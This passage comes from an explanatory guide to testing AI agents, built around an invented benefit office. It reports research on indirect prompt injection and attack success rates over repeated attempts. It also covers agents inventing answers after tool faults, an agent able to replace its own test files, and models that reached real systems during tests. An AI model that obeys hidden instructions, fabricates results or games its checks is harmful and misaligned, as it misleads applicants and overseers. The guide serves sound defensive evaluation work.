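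Testers also have to check that the altered condition affected the run. Two of Kraishan's faults took effect in fewer than three quarters of their trials, because in the other trials the agent never called the affected tool. An agent that never opens a hostile document hasn't shown that it can resist one. When testers compare two systems, both should face the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses matched fault conditions for this reason, and notes that if faults occur at random at each step, longer tasks will have more of them.

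### Why these results stay out of the average

The office should report these results separately, alongside its success rate on representative work. If the testers added 100 attacked applications to 400 ordinary ones, the combined success rate would depend on how many attacks they had time to write.

Weighting the attacks by their real frequency would hide successful attacks in the overall success rate. If one application in 1,000 contained an attack and every attack worked, that rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. The frequency could also change quickly, because people who find an attack that works will probably use it again.

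The office can look up how often its outside services fail and use that to estimate the monthly damage. Suppose the wage register returns incomplete data for 1% of applications, or 100 a month, and this makes 40 of the proposals wrong. That adds 40 wrong proposals to the usual 920. But failures tend to cluster. The office handles about 500 applications per working day, so a fault that lasts all day could affect 500 people, and a monthly average would not show this.

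### Who might want a wrong outcome

To choose attacks, testers can go through their list of steps and ask who would gain from a wrong result and how that person could reach the step. The table gives examples for the invented office.

| Who | What they want | Where they can reach the task | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant | A higher benefit | A forged payslip | Submit forged and genuine payslips and count both kinds of mistake |
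| The former partner | The applicant's new address | An email or phone call to the office | Ask for the address under a false name |
| A stranger | Other people's payments | Text in a document or web page that the system reads | Add hostile text to a copied file |
| A caller posing as a supervisor | A payment without the usual checks | Pressure on a caseworker | Make a test call and see whether the caseworker verifies it |

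Forgery can work even if the AI system does everything right. If the single parent's weekend payslip were forged to show 100 euros instead of 400, a correct calculation would still give 540 euros, which is 90 too much. The system can catch the forgery only by checking the payslip against another source, such as the employer.

Attacks often exploit the connections between parts of a system. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyses 342 security reports from Reddit and GitHub about the AI agent OpenClaw. Common problems included weak access controls and exposed private data. The paper attributes many of them to untrusted material, tools, passwords and settings being combined without clear boundaries between them. The researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit every reported weakness, but the reports are a good reason to test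 the whole system as well as the model.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads in order to redirect it. This is possible because the harness gives the model its instructions and the documents together as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Unlike a forged payslip, which gives the system a false fact, an injection is meant to make it do something else, such as send the applicant's file to a stranger.

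Testers need three measures:

- **Success when clean** is the share of normal runs in which the system does the real task correctly.
- **Success under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which it still does the real task correctly.
- **Attack success** is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they want.

Suppose the invented office tests the system on 200 files. The system proposes the right amount for 184 of them, so its success rate on clean files is 92%. The testers then add to each file a document designed to make the system send the applicant's data outside the office.

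| Result on 200 attacked files | Data stayed in the office | Data went out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount | 169 | 9 | 178 |
| Wrong amount | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

Success under attack is 89% (178 of 200) and attack success is 6% (12 of 200). A tester who checked only the amounts would see success drop from 92% to 89% and miss all 12 leaks. The office should also report that 84.5% of runs (169) produced the right amount without leaking data. To find out whether the hostile text caused the drop, the testers could add a harmless document of the same length to each file and run the files again.

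*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements for most of the 19 models it tested on 40 computer tasks, such as fixing software and organising files. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 92.5% of runs without an attack and 94.3% of runs with one, but the attack succeeded in 26.3% of attacked runs. It therefore completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least a fifth of attacked runs. The researchers found that it often treated the hostile instructions as a legitimate part of the job.

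A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, because many of its runs reached a spending limit and stopped early, which can also leave the task unfinished.

One defence, adding explicit warnings to the instructions, reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where the models were especially vulnerable. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for one model and fell by 16.9 for another. An office that adds such a warning should therefore repeat its ordinary tests as well as its attack tests.

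### One attempt and many

An attacker can often try again, and needs to succeed only once. The chance of at least one success follows the same formula as pass@k. If each attempt has a 3% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Real attempts are rarely independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some cases are much harder than others, as with repeated attempts at ordinary tasks. Since the success rate still rose sharply with more attempts, testers should always report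 the number of attempts.

The office partly controls how many attempts an attacker gets. An applicant who can upload 50 documents without anyone noticing gets 50 attempts. The office could alert a caseworker when the system detects hostile text, and then test whether the alert arrives and how the caseworker responds.

Results also depend on what the agent can do. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, so resistance is improving. These figures describe other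 systems, so the benefit office would still need its own test.

### Why fixed attacks are too easy

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of indirect prompt injection. It gave agents purpose-built tools for tasks such as email and banking, and contained 629 attack cases. Its successors use more realistic systems. For *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), Niu, Qu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on copies of three real agent platforms. The attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70% across 15 combinations of platform and model. Moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to a more secure version cut the rate from 70% to 22%, partly because that version lacked some features that attackers could use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed near 22% on every platform.

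A fixed set of attacks tests whether a system resists those attacks, but a real attacker can study the system and change approach after each failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

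The researchers later reran a selection of the successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have reported a success rate of 0%, although competitors had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, 44–81% of the time.

The competition also made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in real life. Participants could read the conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they couldn't continue an attack over several turns, and most scenarios required the agent's final reply to conceal what had happened. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in an office.

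The benefit office could run a fixed set of attacks after every software change, and also pay skilled testers to attack a copy of the system for, say, 40 hours. The testers should see the result of each attempt and be free to change their approach. The office would report how many attempts and hours they needed for their first success, or that no attempt succeeded in the time allowed.

Testing should also cover protections that still work after an attack fools the model. For example, the harness could block any change to a bank account until the applicant confirms it by phone. A tester can send an unconfirmed change directly to the harness and check that it is blocked. If it is, the payment is safe from this kind of attack even if the model follows a hostile instruction.

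### When a dependency fails

When a dependency fails, a system can finish correctly by another route, wait, stop and report the problem, or continue incorrectly. The table lists conditions that the invented office should test.

| Condition | Example | Acceptable response | Carrying on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source down | The wage register doesn't answer | Use the payslips on file, if the rules allow it | Treat the applicant as having no wages |
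| Source slow | The register takes ten minutes | Wait, then continue | Propose an amount before the answer arrives |
| Source stale | The register hasn't updated since February | Ask the applicant for a March payslip | Use February's wages for March |
| Partial answer | The register returns only the main job | Compare it with the file and report the gap | Propose 570 euros |
| Changed format | Wages arrive in cents instead of euros | Stop and report the change | Read 1,500 euros as 150,000 and refuse the benefit |
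| Reviewer absent | The caseworker is away for two weeks | Pass the file to a colleague | Pay without approval |
| Request sent twice | The bank's confirmation gets lost | Ask the bank whether it has paid | Pay 450 euros again |

The best response also depends on how long the wait lasts. Waiting an hour for the wage register does no harm, but waiting three weeks could leave the applicant unable to pay the rent. Each test therefore needs a time limit after which the system must get a report to someone who can act on it. Testers should also restore the service and check that the system resumes processing the waiting applications.

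*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents under fault conditions, and its definition of each fault includes whether retrying can work. For example, retrying may get past a brief network delay but will not restore a suspended account.

### What agents do after a fault

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), four agents worked on 30 tasks that used real files, real databases and a local web server. Software introduced one of nine faults at a chosen point in each task. Some faults had a 50% chance of clearing on a retry, and others were permanent. Every task had another route to the right answer.

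The researchers compared each final answer with the correct one. The table shows the results for all 2,100 runs with a planned fault and for some individual faults.

| Fault | Correct | No false answer | Made-up or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Corrupted data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
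| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Missing data was the most dangerous fault because the rest of the data looked normal. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The true rate of wrong answers for this fault is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the runs the fault took effect but changed nothing. The middle column somewhat overstates the agents' honesty because it includes runs that ended without any answer.

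Two agents with similar success rates can give false answers at very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of runs versus 67.6%) but gave a false answer more than three times as often (19.0% versus 5.5%). The other two agents used older Llama models, so the overall rates may understate how well today's best systems perform.

A larger model isn't necessarily more robust to faults. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, compared two models from the same family, one six times the size of the other. Faults reduced the average task score across both models from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

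Other experiments support the finding that agents handle visible errors better than hidden ones. Kraishan's agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

An empty search result can be just as misleading. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined agents using real data services, and 94 of its 192 runs ended with a search that returned nothing. In 41% of these cases, the agent wrongly concluded that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

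Better instructions can help when the fault is visible in the data. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable tool results, such as a blacked-out account balance. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and the value was blacked out. The overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the model first had to state whether the retrieval had worked.

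But this is unlikely to work when the data looks complete. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not fall when part of the data was missing. Kraishan also found no improvement from asking agents to check each result. A sales table with half its rows missing may look complete, so the agent needs information from elsewhere. The wage register could, for example, return a count of the jobs it has on record for the applicant, and the harness could stop if it receives fewer.

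### A request sent twice

A lost confirmation needs its own test. Suppose the bank pays the single parent 450 euros, but its confirmation never reaches the office. The system may pay the parent twice if it resends the order, but if it assumes that every unanswered order went through, another applicant whose payment failed may get nothing.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is to give each payment a fixed number, so that the bank can recognise a repeated order and ignore it. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using recorded model requests and a simulated record system. In 200 trials in which the software crashed after an action or received the same request again, each of three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, while the version with full protection never repeated it.

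Software that prevents a second payment can still leave the office unsure whether the first one arrived. After a crash, the full version queried the receiving system to find out what had happened. When Xu turned off this step, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crash trials it could not determine whether the action had taken place. In the benefit office, the application would remain stuck even though the applicant had the money. The test should therefore count the payments and also apply the usual checks on the final state.

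The full version was about seven times slower than the simplest one. It still handled three operations a second on the slower of two test computers, which would be plenty for an office with 10,000 applications a month. When it could not save proof of its actions, it left 75 of 100 unfinished, so the office would need someone to deal with them. Xu's trials reused only 24 constructed cases, so they are good evidence of how the protections work but not of how often such failures occur.

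### Keeping tests away from real systems

Attack and fault tests deliberately make harmful actions more likely, so a mistake in the test environment can harm people outside it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

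Nobody noticed the incidents quickly. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of them. The fourth happened in January but came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The lesson for testers is that a statement in the instructions doesn't isolate anything. The network and the access rights have to make contact with real systems impossible, even if the model tries. Before each round of tests, the benefit office should:

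- try to reach the internet, the bank and the live database from inside the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails;
- replace real passwords, email addresses and phone numbers with ones that work only in the test;
- agree in writing with any outside partner who checks the connections;
- watch outgoing traffic during the test and stop if anything unexpected leaves.

An isolated test can still use real software. Niu and colleagues ran the real agent software inside sealed copies and simulated only the outside Google services. They also planted fake passwords with unique markers so that a program could detect any that leaked. The benefit office could also run its real software, with stand-ins for the bank and the post, although simulated services can distort the results.

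A stand-in can't show whether the real bank ignores a repeated payment number. To find out, the office could use the bank's test service. If there isn't one, an employee could send one cent between two of the office's accounts, repeat the order with the same number, and check that only one cent arrives.

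## Scoring the whole and deciding whether to release

After testing the search, the proposals, the reviewers and the payments separately, an organisation still has to decide whether to use the system. It needs a score for the complete task and a comparison with how it does the task now. It should also decide which failures would rule out release, however good the score.

### One score for the complete task

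In the invented benefit office, 90.8% of the AI system's proposals are right, and the caseworkers' review raises the share of right decisions to 95.4%. Suppose the system then carries out 97% of those right decisions correctly, with the money in the right account, a letter the applicant can read and no side effects. The share of tasks completed correctly is:

0.954 × 0.97 = 92.5%

The 90.8% doesn't appear in this calculation because the 95.4% already includes it. Multiplying all three figures would count the wrong proposals twice and give 84%.

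Therefore, 745 of the 10,000 applications a month go wrong. In 459 of them the decision is wrong, and in the other 286 it is right but something goes wrong afterwards. An office that scored only its decisions would miss more than a third of its failures.

The calculation assumes that testers measured the 97% on correct decisions drawn from the office's normal mix of work. If they tested payments only on files with a single bank account, the true rate is probably lower. The office should therefore check the 92.5% with an end-to-end test, which would also catch faults in the handovers between steps.

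### Comparing the system with caseworkers alone

A score of 92.5% is hard to judge until the office knows how well its caseworkers do without the system. The table adds invented figures for caseworkers who decide each application themselves and type in the payments. A serious error is one that leaves someone without the benefit for a month or more, or sends money or personal data to the wrong person.

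| Each month in the invented office | Caseworkers alone | AI system with review |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Right decisions carried out correctly | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Tasks that end wrong | 688 | 745 |
| Serious errors | 80 | 160 |
| Caseworkers' time on decisions | 5,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Cost of that time and of the system | 200,000 euros | 65,000 euros |
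| Typical wait for a decision | 21 days | 4 days |

The caseworkers make fewer wrong decisions than the system but more typing mistakes, so the two processes complete almost the same share of tasks. The system is much cheaper, even if correcting its extra wrong decisions uses up some of the savings. It is also much faster, which matters to an applicant who is behind on rent.

But serious errors double. The office saves 50 hours of work for each additional serious error, and whether that is a fair exchange can't be settled by a formula. Applicants should have a say in the decision, because they bear the errors while the office gets the savings. The comparison should also include cheaper improvements to the present process. For example, an automatic check on typed account numbers might prevent many of the caseworkers' payment mistakes without any AI.

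### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

The 92.5% figure counts a task as a success only if every part is right. Partial credit would score each task by the share of checks it passed. Suppose one system passes three of the four checks described earlier (award, payment, letter and everything else) on every application. Another passes all four on 75% of applications and none on the rest. Both score 75% with partial credit, but the first never completes a task correctly and the second completes 7,500 a month.

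The strict score is therefore the one to use for a release decision, but partial credit is more useful to developers. The first system may need only one repair to work, which a strict score of 0% would not show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can make real progress on complex tasks before their final scores improve.

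Neither score measures harm. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code. Both get zero under a strict score. Partial credit with equal weights deducts the same amount for a letter in the wrong language as for a payment to the wrong person. The office should therefore record how serious each failure was alongside the strict score.

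### Gates that the average cannot override

A gate is a condition the system must meet before release, whatever its average score. The office needs gates because an average can hide severe harm to a small group, as the results for applicants who need an interpreter showed.

The table shows gates for the invented office, with results from the tests in earlier sections and a few new ones.

| What the gate covers | Condition | Result | Verdict |
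|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Tasks completed correctly at most 3 points below caseworkers alone, allowing for uncertainty | 0.6 points below, and at worst 2.9 | Pass |
| Serious errors | No more often than caseworkers alone | 1.6% of tasks, compared with 0.8% | Fail |
| Groups | No group gets wrong decisions more than 1.5 times as often as everyone else | 10% for applicants who need an interpreter, 4.4% for the rest | Fail |
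| Attacks | Hostile text causes no leak in 300 attacked files | 12 leaks in the first 200 | Fail |
| Dependency failures | At most 5 wrong proposals per 100 when the wage register returns incomplete data | 40 per 100 | Fail |
| Irreversible errors | No payment before a caseworker's approval in 300 cases | None in 300 | Pass |

The office should not release this system, although its average is acceptable. It could consider a more limited release, such as only for renewals by applicants who don't need an interpreter. That might solve the problem with groups, but renewals can also contain hostile text, so the system would still fail the gate for attacks.

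The office has to set the conditions before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to release could decide afterwards that 12 leaks are tolerable. The office also has to justify the conditions, because they are value judgements. Even a three-point allowance on the average would permit 300 more failed applications a month.

### How certain the results are

Suppose the office measured each process on 1,000 randomly chosen applications. A different 1,000 would have given slightly different results. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured on n independent cases is approximately:

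p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the AI system, this gives 92.5%, with a 95% interval of 90.9–94.1%. If the office repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The same method, applied to the difference between the two processes, puts the AI system between 2.9 points worse and 1.7 points better than caseworkers alone. The office therefore can't tell which process completes more tasks correctly, but it has fairly good evidence that the AI system isn't more than three points worse.

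The figures for serious errors are less certain, because they come from 16 cases with the AI system and eight without it. Chance could produce a gap of that size. The office should still treat the gate as failed, because passing requires evidence that the system meets the condition, and an unclear result doesn't provide it.

Repeated runs can make a test look more precise than it is. If the office ran 100 applications ten times each, it would have 1,000 results but only 100 different cases. If each application either always succeeded or always failed, the extra runs would add no information about other applications, and the margin would be 5.2 points, not the 1.6 points calculated by treating every result as a separate case. Testers can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs of each case and calculating the interval from the 100 averages.

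The formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can use the rule of three instead. They look for the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in n independent cases:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The system passed the gate for irreversible errors, but up to 1% of its payments could still go out before approval. That would be 100 a month if every application led to a payment. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a failure. A rule in the harness that blocks every unapproved payment would probably protect applicants better than a longer test.

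The rule assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, so it gives little reassurance about attackers, who look for whatever the test left out. It also fails if the office keeps trying new versions until one passes. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test by luck. If the office tested 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. After choosing a version, the office should test it again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

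### A proposal to drop human review

Suppose a manager in the invented office wants to stop reviewing renewals because a test of 300 found no serious error in the system's proposals. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1%, or 70 serious errors a month among 7,000 renewals.

The evidence is weaker if it comes from the normal review queue, where caseworkers may miss errors. If they catch 60% of serious errors, finding none in 300 renewals is compatible with a serious error rate of about 1.7%, or roughly 117 errors a month. An independent person should therefore determine the correct outcome of each tested renewal.

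Dropping review would also increase the number of ordinary errors. The system gets 280 renewals a month wrong, and at the catch and overturn rates given earlier, review reduces that number to 179. Without review, the office would save 700 hours a month and make about 100 more wrong decisions.

A better argument for the proposal is that caseworkers could spend the 700 hours on appeals and files with conflicting records. If that raised their catch rate on those cases from 60% to 90%, as in the earlier plan for redistributing review time, they would stop 132 more errors, which is more than the office would add among renewals.

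The office shouldn't drop review based on that calculation alone. Nobody has measured the 90%, and the test of 300 renewals can't rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors. The office also promised applicants that a person would look at every decision, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. A reasonable next step would be to keep reviewing every renewal while an independent person rechecks a random tenth of them. If the recheck found no serious errors, the office would have a clean sample of 3,000 renewals after a little over four months.

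### Checking the judge

All these figures depend on the judge, which may be wrong. Suppose the judge passes a fifth of the failed tasks and fails 2% of the successful ones. The two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out, so the judge would report a success rate of about 92%, close to the true 92.5%, despite missing a fifth of the failures.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such problems are common in published tests. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. The checklist covers two main conditions:

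- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a pass means that the agent really completed the task.

Of the ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

The flaws can raise or lower scores. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The judge passes an attempt at one of these tasks if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the files that test its work and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, website changes since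 the benchmark's release had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

The benefit office can check its judge in four ways. It can start with a reference solution, a script that makes exactly the right changes for each case. If the judge fails the script, either the case or the judge is faulty. The checklist recommends using such a script to show that every task is possible.

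Next, the office should check that the judge rejects wrong solutions. Useful ones include a system that does nothing, one that pays everyone 450 euros, and one that does everything correctly but pays twice. The do-nothing system will pass a few cases, because the evaluation set includes some where nothing should be changed. The office should publish the do-nothing system's score as a baseline, and could require a record of why no change was needed.

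A wrong solution of this kind exposed a flaw in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. The judge counted one type of database attack as successful if a particular command appeared in the log, whether or not the database had executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

The third check is blind human grading. Two caseworkers grade a sample of finished tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. The share of cases on which they agree can mislead, because most tasks succeed. If two graders each pass 92.5% of tasks at random, they will agree on 86% of them by chance. Testers therefore calculate how far the agreement exceeds chance:

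corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agree on 90% of tasks, their agreement after correcting for chance is only about 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The office should also report how often the judge passes tasks that human graders fail, and how often it fails tasks that they pass, because the two mistakes have different consequences.

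### Reading the logs

The office's fourth check is to read the logs, which record every message, tool call and result in a run. Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using results from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that more capable agents did worse on. AI judges then read the logs and decided whether the benchmark had graded the attempts correctly, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

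The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. When they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the excluded half of the tasks was only about 1.6%, so removing those tasks was bound to roughly double the average. The increase doesn't show that the agents were twice as good as they had seemed, because nobody knows how they would have done on corrected versions. The finding is much stronger evidence that half the tasks were unfit for measuring anything.

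The logs also showed that persistent customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had similar pass^5 scores. Both models are old, and the comparison uses only 13 tasks, but a company choosing between two agents would want to know about such a difference.

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections to log analysis. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only outcomes matter in the real world. They reply that a test has to predict future behaviour, and an agent that succeeded by a shortcut may fail when conditions change. The third and most practical objection is that reading long logs requires AI judges, which bring back the original problem at extra cost. Kirgis and colleagues argue that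 spotting a specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that researchers learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

That last argument seems right for the benefit office, which could read all 75 failed runs from its test of 1,000 and a random 100 of the successful ones. The amount of checking should depend on the claim. One confirmed leak is enough to fail a gate. But if the office wants to report how often the system takes a shortcut, people need to check the AI judge's labels on logs that the developers didn't use when writing the judge's instructions.

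### Why OpenAI dropped two coding benchmarks

Even a carefully checked benchmark can stop working. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them to create SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug fixes described earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

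Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the task never mentioned that name. The 138 problems were chosen for their difficulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of it.

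The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed broken tasks among the rest.

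The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from tests that accept incomplete work, one of the faults OpenAI found.

The benefit office's files are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. But if developers adjust the system after each failure on the test files, it could improve on those files without improving on new ones. The office should keep a separate set of cases for release decisions, hide it from the developers and replace it regularly.

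### Multiplying the validity of each layer

If the tasks, the simulated users and the judge all have flaws, testers might want a single figure for how far to trust the result. In August 2026, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposed multiplying the validity of the three layers:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judgement)

If the layers score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the result is at most 0.42. Caban suggests independently validating any evaluation that scores 0.50 or less before basing an important decision on it.

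The multiplication assumes that the flaws are independent. Suppose the three scores are the shares of 100 test cases that are sound at each layer. Then 30 cases have a bad task, 20 have an unrealistic simulated user and 25 have a wrong verdict. If the flaws are independent, about 42 cases are sound throughout. That number rises to 70 if the flaws overlap as much as possible and falls to 25 if they overlap as little as possible. The product is therefore not an upper limit unless the flaws are independent.

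Caban expects the product to be too optimistic when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, because those models share biases. That may often be true, but shared weaknesses could also concentrate the flaws in the same cases, leaving more cases with none.

Another difficulty is that the three scores measure different things. Caban defines task validity by how closely the test tasks match the ideal mix, simulation validity by how well simulated and real outcomes agree, and judgement validity by how well graders agree, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of anything. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and could not calculate the total for any of the five benchmark configurations examined because none had a suitable figure for the judge.

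The formula is still a useful reminder that a good judge can't make up for bad tasks. The benefit office should report the three results separately and repair the weakest layer. Caban's advice on graders is easier to apply. It proposes a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.80 when scores decide whether a system goes into use. In the invented example above, the two graders would have to agree on about 97% of tasks to reach 0.80. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of mistake, so the share in the whole field may differ.

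### What the EU AI Act requires

The invented office's system would almost certainly count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits. Most of the Act's testing duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name.

| Subject | Main duty |
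|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | Test before release, against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare it in the instructions for use |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from contact with people or other systems |
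| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Make it resilient to outsiders who try to change its behaviour |

The duty to set thresholds in advance resembles a gate, but the Act doesn't specify the numbers. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could declare that 90.8% of proposals are right, and the office would still have to work out for itself that 92.5% of complete tasks succeed. Article 26 would also require the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

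A regulation amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, also affects tests of different groups. It lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which don't yet apply as of December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay because the bodies writing the technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline.

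Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the invented office released its system in early 2027 and left the design largely unchanged, it could run the system for more than three years before the high-risk duties applied.

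## How work left out of the tests became failures after release

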